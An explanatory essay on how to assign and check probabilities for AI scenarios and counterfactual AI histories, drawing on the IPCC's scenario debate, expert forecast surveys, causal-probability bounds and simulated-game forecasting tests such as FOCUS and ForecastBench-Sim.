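Even the most likely story can be more likely wrong than right. Suppose each of the ten steps has an 80% chance of happening, regardless of whether the others do. The story in which all ten happen then has a probability of 11%, and any other story has at most 2.7%. But there is a 68% chance that at least eight of the steps happen, so it would be fairer to judge such a forecast by how many of its main claims come true than by whether the whole story does.

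The date in a title can mislead in a similar way. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to explain that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and the remaining 48% to later years or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives artificial general intelligence only a 25% chance of arriving by the end of that year, and her median is 2029.

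Kokotajlo has since become more confident about the date. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted him as saying that the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, seems to be coming in 2027 "after all". Even if he is right about the year, much of the rest of the story could still be wrong.

### What the probabilities should describe

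Because detailed stories are so improbable, it makes more sense to give probabilities to classes of histories. Each class contains every history that meets some condition, such as "AI research is at least three times faster by the end of 2030 because of AI". For the probabilities to add up to 100%, the classes must not overlap and must together cover every possible history.

CFG's scenarios don't meet either condition, and CFG didn't design them to. Some of them overlap. One ending of Diplomacy is an unstable pause that gives way to renewed competition, and CFG notes that this outcome may resemble parts of Arms Race or Take-off. If an analyst gave each scenario a probability, it would be unclear which scenario's probability should include a failed pause.

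The set also has gaps. CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. It also ruled out futures in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others while the US leads China by less than a year, calling this combination impossible without an international agreement. Read literally, both conditions would be true if a Chinese developer were a year ahead. The four exclusions that CFG describes leave 210 of the 512 combinations, far more than ten endings can represent.

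Two of CFG's own questions are enough to repair this, if we ask both about the end of 2030. The probabilities here are illustrative.

| By the end of 2030 | One developer is at least a year ahead | No developer is that far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes AI research at least three times faster | 15% | 35% |
| AI speeds up research by less than that | 10% | 40% |

Every possible history belongs in exactly one of the four cells. Take-off and Arms Race would then be examples of what might happen in the top row, and nobody would need to estimate the probability of each story in all its detail.

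Classes like these also make it easier to take account of new evidence. Mother Jones describes a report of 5 November 2026 by METR, the evaluation organisation behind the time-horizon measure. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, as measured by test scores, is very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. This clearly raises the probability of the top row, although METR's measure isn't the same as CFG's. The size of the increase is harder to judge because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

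### The climate scientists' argument

The most thorough earlier debate about whether scenarios should carry probabilities was among climate researchers. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The scenarios followed four broad storylines, assumed no new climate policies, and had no assigned probabilities. The IPCC's 2001 report used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C from 1990 to 2100.

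The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that year. A policymaker needs to know whether the top of such a range is a serious possibility or a remote one. If the experts don't say, he argued, users will make up their own probabilities, with less knowledge and often without noticing.

Such guesses can differ considerably and still be consistent with the published range of 1.4 to 5.8 °C. Someone who treats every value in the range as equally likely gives warming of more than 5 °C an 18% probability. Someone who thinks the middle of the range is most likely, with the probability falling steadily to zero at both ends, gives it 7%.

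Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that scientists can measure and test how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but future emissions depend on choices about technology, politics and ways of life, and no experiment can be repeated to measure how often each choice is made. They feared that probabilities based on expert opinion would hide this uncertainty behind false precision.

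Others soon supplied the missing probabilities, much as Schneider had predicted. Later in 2001, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9 °C. But the IPCC kept publishing scenarios without probabilities. Many later studies described RCP8.5, the highest of its next four main pathways, as "business as usual", although it was never a forecast of what would happen without new policies. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this label was misleading, partly because RCP8.5 assumed a large expansion of coal. Other researchers defended RCP8.5 as a good match for total emissions up to that point. In its 2021 report, the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low but still gave no number.

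This history supports Schneider's claim about users, because a scenario with no stated probability became many people's default forecast. It also gives some support to his opponents, because experts asked for probabilities in 2001 might well have failed to foresee the cheap solar power and new policies that helped make the highest pathway less likely.

### Which arguments carry over to AI?

The course of AI also depends on human choices, including how much companies invest and whether governments intervene. A president who is deciding whether to support a pause gains little from an estimate of the probability that she will support it. But most people who read AI scenarios don't make such decisions. A school system planning its curriculum can treat the president's decision as an uncertain event, like an election. Forecasters can give decision-makers a separate forecast for each option, and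 these forecasts should be interventional if they are meant to show each option's effects.

Grübler and Nakićenović's distinction is also useful for AI. How much models improve with more computation is largely a technical matter that researchers can test, while how much companies spend on computation is a choice. Probabilities for the technical part are therefore better supported. But AI scenarios usually cover five or ten years, whereas the climate scenarios covered a century, so forecasters will soon be able to check their guesses about both parts.

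Another worry is that publishing a forecast can make it wrong. If experts announce a high probability of an AI disaster, governments may act and prevent it. An accurate announcement can still be possible. Suppose that announcing a probability q changes the real probability to 0.6 − 0.5q. Announcing 60% would lower the probability to 30%, but announcing 40% would be accurate, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that an accurate forecast exists as long as people's reaction changes with the forecast without sudden jumps.

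Sudden reactions are more of a problem. If governments ban a technology whenever the announced probability exceeds 50%, and the ban cuts the real probability from 60% to 10%, no announcement is accurate. The experts can still announce that the probability is 60% if governments do nothing.

Schneider's argument about users seems to apply to AI at least as strongly as it did to the climate. Kokotajlo and colleagues added their note about 2027 "to prevent misunderstandings". CFG's readers could also easily supply their own probabilities by treating the five scenarios as equally likely. They would then give fast progress a 60% probability only because CFG wrote three fast scenarios and two gradual ones.

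CFG's scenarios already involve probability judgements. CFG calls scenarios without major disruption "unlikely" in its summary, and it dropped some combinations as implausible. It has in effect given some futures a very low weight, but hasn't said how low or how it would rank the others.

### The weights that experts give

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers a similar range of scenarios without assigning them probabilities. It treats a slowdown, progress at the current rate and a dramatic acceleration as plausible courses for AI up to 2030.

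Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did ask for weights. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public about three levels of AI capability by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can, for example, do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
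- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator that can do almost all freelance software jobs lasting five days.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or days.

These are average probabilities for each group.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
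| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Forecasters disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. The middle half of the AI professionals gave the slow scenario a probability between 16.5% and 60%. For the rapid scenario, the middle half of superforecasters gave 5% to 15%, and the middle half of the public gave 5% to 25%.

The survey asked people how likely a panel of experts would be to choose each of its three scenarios as the best overall match for reality. This question made the scenarios a complete set of alternatives, and Karger and colleagues checked that each person's probabilities added up to 100%. "Slow" therefore includes futures in which AI falls well short of the slow description, because that description would still be the closest of the three. So the economists' 38.6% for "slow" is not the probability that AI will reach the abilities in that description and go no further.

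An earlier survey shows how easily such numbers can be misreported. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) announced the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions more than 300 experts. It originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. Readers pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even if she was certain that "moderate" would get the most votes. The institute corrected the wording of its report.

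The panel's latest published wave ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives forecasts of outcomes under different scenarios but no new probabilities for the scenarios. For example, the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid.

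A reader needs weights to turn forecasts like these into an overall estimate. In the previous wave, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes, the median expert put the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The overall probability is:

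P(catastrophe) = Σ P(catastrophe | scenario) × P(scenario)

The institute's summary gives no figure for moderate progress, but it presumably lies between 2% and 10%. With the economists' weights, the overall probability would then be between about 3% and 7%. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the slow scenario to the rapid one would raise it by 0.8 points. The calculation is rough because it combines answers from two surveys. Both figures are also conditional forecasts, so the fivefold difference between the scenarios does not show how much safer the world would become if someone slowed AI down.

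The weights on rapid progress may also be too low. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd says he underestimated it too.

In the spring of 2026, for example, the median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) predicted that the best AI system would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

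Better scenario probabilities wouldn't settle every argument about AI's consequences. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the economy in the long run came mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and much less from different views of how fast AI would improve. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects annual economic growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, and the median AI professional expects 5.3%.

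### Planning without a single number

A common compromise is to give a range, such as 5% to 25% for rapid progress. When the evidence is poor, a range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure, and it is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose a government can wait, set up a small emergency team, or pay for a full programme of preparation. The table gives illustrative losses for each option.

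| Plan | Loss if progress isn't rapid | Loss if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Small team | 2 | 50 |
| Full programme | 8 | 10 |

If p is the probability of rapid progress, the expected loss is 100p for waiting, 2 + 48p for the small team and 8 + 2p for the full programme. The small team beats waiting whenever p is above 3.8%, so everyone who accepts the range of 5% to 25% should agree that waiting is a mistake. The full programme beats the small team only if p is above 13%, which is inside that range, so choosing between them takes a more precise estimate. The small team is better at the superforecasters' average of 12.6%, and the full programme is better at the economists' 14.0%.

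Philosophers and statisticians make the idea of a range more exact with imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's uncertainty by a set of probability functions. Each function is a complete and consistent assignment of probabilities. One plan is clearly better than another if it has the lower expected loss under every function in the set. Comparing only the ranges of expected losses can miss this. For p between 5% and 25%, the expected loss runs from 4.4 to 14 with the small team and from 5 to 25 with waiting. These ranges overlap, but the small team has the lower expected loss at each of these values of p.

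When the functions disagree, as they do about the full programme, both plans are permissible. That may describe the evidence fairly, but the government still has to choose. Someone must also justify the limits of the set. A person who can't say whether the probability is 12% or 14% may find it just as hard to say why the range should stop at 25% and not at 40%.

Other methods start from deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on the right model or the right probabilities. They look for plans that do acceptably well in many scenarios, even if none is the best in any one scenario. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a version called robust decision making. They run a plan through many simulated futures and identify the conditions in which it fails. They leave probabilities until the end, when they ask whether those conditions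 are likely enough to justify changing the plan. For the government in the example, this would turn a vague dispute about AI's future into the question of whether the probability of rapid progress is above 13%.

Zvi Mowshowitz applies a similar test without any calculation. His *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the probability that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He rejects plans that need more time than that, and plans that fail if the crucial events come later. He worries that some people have started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

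Choosing a robust plan still involves probabilities, because the result depends heavily on which scenarios the planner includes. Suppose the government picks the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. In the table that is the full programme, whose worst loss is 10. Now add a scenario in which a future government abuses the programme's powers, with losses of 0 for waiting, 5 for the small team and 200 for the full programme. The government would then choose the small team, even if the probability of abuse were one in a million. Leaving the scenario out would make the full programme the choice again, but only by treating the probability of abuse as zero.

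Critics of such methods therefore say that any choice between plans implies some weighting of the scenarios. They are largely right. With the losses in the first table, a government that waits is acting as if rapid progress had a probability below 3.8%, even if it has never discussed the number. But no weights are needed if one plan is better in every scenario. A single choice also shows only which side of a threshold the probability is on, and the threshold moves if the government expects a disaster to do less harm than the table assumes. And someone who always minimises the worst case may make a series of choices that no single set of probabilities could explain.

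## Can a probability for an unrealised history be checked?

Planners can wait to see which scenario comes closest to the truth, but nobody can observe a history that didn't happen. Even a perfect experiment would leave many claims about such histories unsettled.

Suppose a foundation funds AI laboratories at random, and 60% of the laboratories it funds succeed, compared with 30% of those it turns down. The experiment is so large that sampling error doesn't matter. The director of a funded laboratory that succeeded asks how likely it would have been to fail without the money. Given these figures, the answer could be anything from 50% to 100%.

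To see why, sort 100 typical laboratories by how each would do with and without funding. The experiment shows that 60 would succeed with it and 30 without it, but not how many would succeed either way. These are the two extremes:

| Type of laboratory | As few as possible succeed either way | As many as possible succeed either way |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 0 | 30 |
| Succeeds only with funding | 60 | 30 |
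| Succeeds only without funding | 30 | 0 |
| Fails either way | 10 | 40 |

In the first column, all 60 funded successes needed the money, so the director's answer is 100%. In the second, only 30 of the 60 did, so the answer is 50%. We couldn't find out which answer is right by running a bigger experiment, because no laboratory can be both funded and unfunded.

The same reasoning works for any success rates. Let p be the rate with funding, q the rate without it, and a the share of laboratories that succeed either way. Then a can't be larger than p or q, and it can't be smaller than p + q − 1, because the four groups would then add up to more than 100%. The probability that a funded success needed the money is (p − a)/p, so

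max(0, (p − q)/p) ≤ probability ≤ min(1, (1 − q)/p)

*Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) calls this quantity the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, explain that frequencies alone can only bound such probabilities, but further assumptions can sometimes narrow the bounds to a single value. For example, if funding never causes a laboratory to fail, the third row is empty and the probability is exactly 50%. That assumption is plausible but not certain, since money can also lead a laboratory to hire too fast.

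*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that more detailed data can also narrow the range. Suppose half the laboratories are experienced, and succeed 90% of the time with funding and 60% without. The other half are new, and succeed 30% of the time with funding and never without. The overall rates are still 60% and 30%. But at least 50% of the experienced laboratories must succeed with or without funding, so the range for the probability that a funded success would have failed without funding shrinks to between 50% and 58%.

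Claims that OpenAI would have failed without a certain donor raise the same kind of question as the director's, but they are harder to assess because nobody has randomly assigned funding among a large number of organisations like OpenAI.

### Should anyone ask such questions?

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks that science should mostly avoid counterfactuals. In "Causal Inference without Counterfactuals" (2000), he argued that conclusions shouldn't depend on assumptions that no observation could test. The two columns of the table predict the same results in every possible experiment, yet one gives the director a probability of 100% and the other 50%. A foundation deciding whom to fund next needs only the 60% and the 30%. Dawid also criticised the idea that each laboratory's result under each option is already fixed, which he called fatalism.

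*Causal modelling without introducing counterfactuals or abstract distributions* (2024) gives some support to this view. It describes counterfactual outcomes as "widely seen as at least conceptually problematic" and offers a framework for causal inference that does not use them.

Judea Pearl replied that we can test some counterfactuals if the unobserved conditions stay the same. After measuring the current through a resistor at one voltage, we can use Ohm's law to calculate what it would have been at another, then change the voltage and check. *Counterfactuals for the Future* (Bynum, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. If the noise terms for a person or organisation reflect something stable about it, what would have happened last time is a guide to what will happen next time. For example, a laboratory with an unusually good team may keep that team for years. But the AI field of 2017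 no longer exists, so nobody can test how it would have developed without the transformer.

Another reply is that some people can't avoid the question. The Tuck School of Business's *Using Science to Imagine an Alternative Reality* describes a lawsuit over a patient who died of breast cancer after her insurer refused to approve a scan. The court wants to know the probability that screening would have saved her. Dawid accepted that courts ask about individual cases, but thought their answers would always be partly arbitrary.

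A range is sometimes enough. If only 20% of unfunded laboratories had succeeded, the lower limit for the director would be (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6, or 67%. She could then say that the money probably made the difference, without making an untestable assumption. Dawid's advice seems right for decisions about the future, where the success rates are all we need. Applied to credit and blame, it would rule out questions that people have good reason to ask, so it is better to answer them with a range.

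### What FOCUS found

In a simulated world, researchers can change one thing and run history again, which is why IARPA's FOCUS programme used simulations. IARPA had noted that little research existed on which methods produce accurate counterfactual forecasts, and therefore little evidence that the lessons organisations draw from their past are usually right. IARPA says hundreds of people took part in the programme.

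Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* reports that in the first round, four competing teams answered questions about the strategy game Civilization V, a chess variant, the spread of species in an artificial world, and a fictional epidemic called PurplePox. Tetlock, who worked on one of the teams, says in Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that Civilization V appealed to IARPA because it is complex and random, and its early events shape later ones. Real history has the same features, but in the game researchers can check the answers.

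In one question, forecasters read a 57-page report on a game in which the Inca were by far the strongest empire by turn 500. They had to estimate what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. The organisers could measure the river's effect by running the game many times.

Ezra Karger, then an economics student, began with 50 practice games that his team could simulate. Each game had six players, so he had 300 cases for calculating how often different outcomes occurred. His teammate Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist, began by condensing the report into about 200 words. They considered what the river would change only after these first steps. One argument they discussed was that a weaker Inca empire might do better because its rivals would attack someone else.

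The team that came first included Karger and Rich among its 30 superforecasters, and scored 0.6 standard deviations higher on accuracy than a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts. A team from the defence contractor Raytheon BBN came second, at 0.37 standard deviations above the control group. It had recruited members of the public, screened them with intelligence and personality tests, and given them a fixed sequence of individual and group work. The fourth team did about as well as the control group. In *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis*, McDermott, Veinott and colleagues (2021) describe that team's five-stage method, which they adapted to each set of questions.

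These results show that some people are better than others at counterfactual questions with known answers. They don't clearly show why, because the two best teams used particular methods but had also selected their members. Subject knowledge didn't guarantee success. Epidemiologists who advised the superforecasters on PurplePox also made their own predictions, which the psychologist Barbara Mellers told Quartz were "way off".

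Some of the Raytheon team's researchers later studied how to combine forecasts within a small group. In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, teams of three spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions about simulated games. Each member worked through the causes, made a forecast, discussed it with the team and then revised it. The researchers compared ten ways of weighting the members' judgements. The best included each person's earlier forecast as well as the final one, and improved the team's score by 0.0066 over an unweighted combination.

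A forecast that its author has already revised is still worth keeping, because its errors differ from those in the later forecast and some of them cancel out. Discussion can also lead everyone to the same mistake. Widmer and colleagues note that members had done most of their causal analysis before the first forecast, so it wasn't a wild guess. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about the factual outcome made the teams slightly worse. All the differences were small, though, and when researchers compare ten methods, one can easily come first by luck.

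It is unclear how far any of this applies to AI history. Tetlock calls the step from simulated worlds to the real one a "leap of faith". FOCUS forecasters could practise on 50 games, while someone who studies the transformer has only one history to learn from. PurplePox, the hardest of the four simulations, was perhaps a closer comparison, because forecasters saw data from a single county and had to predict the effect of closing schools across a whole island.

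### Language models in a simulated world

Karger later helped build a similar test for AI systems, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026). It uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. The researchers stop each game at turn 60, give the forecaster a report on it, and ask about later turns, up to turn 270. Because the rest of the game runs on a computer, they can score every forecast immediately.

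The test has 4,655 yes-or-no questions drawn from 11 games, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Another 2,310 questions ask for a quantity, such as the number of cities. The forecaster answers these with five points of a probability distribution, and the researchers score the answers with an extension of the Brier score to whole distributions.

Nine language models with results on every part of the test had average Brier scores between 0.220, for GPT-5.1, and 0.313, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models averaged 0.205 on questions 30 turns ahead and 0.287 on questions 150 turns ahead. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models' average at 150 turns. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so their errors didn't come simply from misreading the reports.

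Rare disasters were especially hard to forecast. In another analysis of the same kind of question, a model estimated the amount of money that each civilization had a 10% chance of falling below. In its longest-range forecasts, about half the civilizations fell below that amount.

To test interventional forecasts, Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, made one change and let the copy continue. The change either switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. Each model forecast the same events with and without being told about the change, and the researchers compared both forecasts with what happened in the altered game. On average, all nine models forecast more accurately when told about the change, with gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

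Those gains show that the models' probabilities moved in a helpful direction, but not that the models estimated the size of the effect well. Suppose a model raises its probability from 40% to 50% and the event happens. Its Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.25, whether the change of government made the event slightly more likely or nearly certain.

The researchers also tested whether models react merely to the presence of an "if" clause by giving Claude Opus 4.5 a placebo, a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score barely moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real change of government, the score rose to 0.360. Lee and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition. But a higher Brier score is worse, so the model's forecasts became much less accurate. The researchers don't reconcile this with the gains they report for every model, so the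 evidence that language models can forecast the effects of interventions is still weak.

A small human trial was no more encouraging. Ten people answered 24 questions about quantities in two games. Their combined forecast scored 0.154 (lower is better), slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The researchers conclude only that people can take the test.

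They also describe the interventions as demonstrations, and warn that skill in a simplified game with fixed rules and computer-controlled opponents may not transfer to a world of adaptable people. This test also differs from AI history because its forecasters see nothing after turn 60, which makes their forecasts interventional. FOCUS came closer to a backward-looking counterfactual, because its forecasters saw how the original game had ended.

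### The same random draws or new ones?

Researchers who re-run a simulated history have to choose between drawing new random numbers and reusing the original ones. Lee and colleagues don't say which they did when they continued their altered games.

Suppose a simulator gives each laboratory in the funding example a random number between 0 and 1. Two programmers write different rules for success:

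| | With funding | Without funding |
|---|---|---|
| First programmer | Number below 0.6 | Number below 0.3 |
| Second programmer | Number below 0.6 | Number above 0.7 |

Both simulators produce success rates of 60% with funding and 30% without. If we rerun the funded laboratories that succeeded, this time without funding, 70% fail in either simulator when we use new random numbers. When we reuse the original numbers, 50% fail in the first simulator and 100% in the second, which are the two ends of Tian and Pearl's range. A simulator's answer to the director's question therefore depends on an assumption its programmer made, which no experiment could test.

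As with Morgenbesser's coin, whether to use new draws or the original ones depends on the question. New draws show what a change would do in general, such as how often a civilization survives if its river dries up, while the original draws are for questions about one particular history, such as whether this laboratory needed its grant.

Reusing the original random numbers is also difficult when a game takes them all from one long list, as many do. If 500 extra gold pays for an army that fights one extra battle, the battle uses the next number on the list, and every later event gets a number that originally went to a different event. A programmer can avoid this by attaching a separate number to each event, such as the harvest in a certain city on turn 80, but must then decide which events in the two histories count as the same. An event that occurs only in the altered history still needs a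 new number.

New draws also allow better scoring. Suppose an event has a true probability p in the simulation and a forecaster says f. Her average Brier score will be

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part is pure luck. If p is 0.6, a forecaster who says 60% scores 0.24 on average and one who says 50% scores 0.25, so we learn very little from a single result about which is better. After 1,000 re-runs, we would know p to within about three percentage points and could score the first part alone. Lee and colleagues suggest this as a future extension. We can't measure p this way for a real history, because it has occurred only once.

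### Training the networks that history passed over

Researchers can re-run some parts of real AI history. For example, Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers, both of which anyone with enough computing power can still train.

The same researchers also removed individual innovations from small modern networks and measured how much more computation the networks then needed. An earlier estimate had put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10, and they estimated from other papers that further innovations explained less than another factor of 10. They could account for most of the total, about 6,930-fold, only by including gains that grow with scale, and the move from LSTMs to transformers contributed most of that. If they are right, the absence of any single innovation would usually have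 made little difference, but the transformer is an exception.

But removing one part from a finished network isn't the same as removing it from history. Suppose two techniques both prevent training from becoming unstable. If we take out either, the other still works and the cost hardly rises. If we take out both, training fails. Testing one technique at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Such tests can also overstate a part's importance, because engineers have tuned the rest of a modern network to suit that part and would have tuned it differently without it.

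Training an older design at modern scale avoids some of the extrapolation. In 2025 a team that included Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, released a language model with 7 billion parameters based on an improved LSTM called xLSTM. They reported results comparable to those of similarly sized transformers. This supports the suspicion that small experiments with old LSTMs exaggerate the LSTM's disadvantage. But the team could draw on years of experience with large transformers, including methods for preparing data and keeping big networks stable. Researchers in a world without transformers might have taken much longer to reach the same design.

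These experiments can show what a technology is capable of, because a network trained today obeys the same mathematics as one trained in 2018, but not whether Google would have paid for the training run, investors would have waited, or anyone would have released the result to the public. Those decisions depended on what particular people believed at the time, and we can't put them back in that position.

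### Predicting documents that nobody has read

Historians can test some of their beliefs about institutions by predicting what undiscovered evidence will show. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, call this retrodiction. In one of their examples, a historian had concluded that the issue of Britain's First World War debts to the United States was effectively settled in 1940, but archives later showed that it caused diplomatic tension for decades.

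Gill and colleagues propose four ways to make such tests routine. Historians can end an article with specific predictions and levels of confidence, or register their predictions before they visit an archive. They can also look for predictions in other people's published work and check them against new evidence. The most ambitious proposal is a tournament in which the organisers have recently released documents and the participants predict their contents. A tournament could include many more predictions than a single article, which would make it easier to tell skill from luck.

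This would suit AI history quite well, because companies hold old emails, budgets and research plans, and lawsuits have already made some of OpenAI's early emails public. Before such material comes out, an analyst could, for example, give a 70% probability that at least one laboratory outside Google was testing attention without LSTMs in early 2017. If the documents show that one was, her Brier score is 0.09.

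Retrodiction tests what an analyst believes about the actual past, which, as Gill and colleagues point out, is different from imagining an alternative one. Documents could settle whether researchers were already close to the transformer idea in 2017, but even then they couldn't show how likely a chatbot would have been without the transformer paper. Some documents will never become public, and the ones that companies release may not be typical of the ones they keep.

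It is tempting to use language models for a related test. We could ask a model to forecast from the viewpoint of January 2017, check its answers against what happened, and then ask it about 2017 without the transformer paper. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain why good results in such tests can be misleading:

- **Leaks from search.** A search for "jan 6" restricted to dates before 2020 returned pages about American electoral politics, although the date became famous only in 2021.
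- **Leaks from training.** The date at which a model's knowledge supposedly ends is unreliable. When told that its knowledge ended a month later than its official date, a version of GPT-4o described a meeting that it had otherwise professed not to know about.
- **Leaks from the question.** If someone in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to 100 and already has the answer, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026.

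Neither people nor models can easily set aside what they have learned about ChatGPT. Testing a model trained only on text from before 2017 would be fairer, but there is far less such text, so the model would probably make worse forecasts.

### Consistency and agreement

We can check whether a person's probabilities are consistent even when there is no outcome to compare them with. If someone says that, without the transformer paper, a chatbot had a 45% chance of appearing by the end of 2022 and a 40% chance by the end of 2023, they have made a mistake, because the second period includes the first.

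A less obvious check uses forecasts that we can score to set limits on interventional ones. In the 2017 example, the forecaster put the probability of no transformer paper that year at 34%, and the probability of a chatbot by the end of 2022 at 17% if there was no paper. She therefore gave about 6% to "no paper, but a chatbot" and about 28% to "no paper and no chatbot". If a court order blocking the paper changes nothing in futures where no paper would have appeared anyway, her interventional forecast must be between about 6% and 72% (100% − 28%). Her interventional forecast, also 34%, passes, but so would 10% or 70%, and the check becomes weaker as the condition becomes rarer.

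Paleka and other researchers reported in separate work that language models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores. Checking consistency can therefore help to identify careless forecasters, but not a careful forecaster who starts from false beliefs about how AI research works.

Another approach is to reward people for agreeing with other skilled forecasters. In 2021 Karger, Tetlock and two colleagues proposed a version called reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster predicts the median answer of a separate group with a good track record, without being able to communicate with that group. If nobody knows what the others will say, the best strategy may be to work out the truth and expect them to do the same. On questions with known answers, the researchers found that this worked about as well as rewarding accuracy directly. They also used it to estimate how many deaths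 different Covid policies would prevent, which nobody could observe for policies that governments didn't adopt.

The weakness is that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. For example, a superforecaster who perfectly predicted the 2.3% probability her colleagues gave to AI reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad would have scored very well, even though the forecast was very bad.

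Rewarding agreement can also lead forecasters to withhold useful knowledge. Suppose an engineer who worked at a rival laboratory in 2017 knows that her team was weeks away from the transformer. She thinks rediscovery within a year was 90% likely, but expects other forecasters, who don't know about her team, to say 40%. If her reward depends on matching them, she has an incentive to say 40% too. This is a serious problem for AI history, where much of the best evidence is known only to a few insiders. The method is more useful when everyone has the same evidence and we mainly want them to think hard about it.

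### When a forecast's condition fails

Forecasts about the future can also become impossible to score in the ordinary way. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published forecasts that assume AI progress will be as fast as is technically feasible. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, that assumption is false if read strictly, and the forecasts are now conditional on a history that isn't happening.

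That reading is probably too strict. Companies always leave some feasible work undone, so if every departure counted, the forecasts could never have been scored. It would be more useful to ask how much delay the pauses caused.

Suppose a forecast says that AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Suppose also that pauses never speed up progress, and that together they cost at most six months. (These figures are illustrative.) There are three possible results:

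| The milestone arrives | The forecast that assumed no slowdown |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | Correct, because it would have arrived at least as early without the pauses |
| In the first half of 2029 | Unresolved, because the pauses may or may not explain the delay |
| After June 2029 | Wrong, because the pauses can't explain the whole delay |

As with the funded laboratories, assuming the direction of an effect lets us partly answer a question we otherwise couldn't answer. The assumption could be false here too, because a pause might free researchers to find better algorithms, or prevent an accident that would have led to a longer ban.

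The six months is itself a counterfactual estimate, and a forecaster whose milestone is late will be tempted to say that the pauses delayed development by a year. It would therefore be best to agree on a limit before the deadline. The length of a pause is a poor guide to that limit, because a company that stops one kind of training may continue other research, and its competitors may not stop at all. METR estimated in November 2026 that development at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in previous years. This is some evidence against a long delay there, although it doesn't measure how fast development would have been without the pauses.

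Discarding every forecast whose condition fails would also bias the record. Companies are more likely to pause when their models are unexpectedly powerful. Suppose that fast progress has a true probability of 50%, and that companies pause in 60% of the futures with fast progress and 10% of the others. Out of 100 futures, 65 have no pause, and progress is fast in only 20 of those. A forecaster who correctly said 50% would be scored only on those 65 futures, and progress would be fast in just 31% of them. She would seem to have overestimated the chance of fast progress because most of the futures with fast progress had been discarded.

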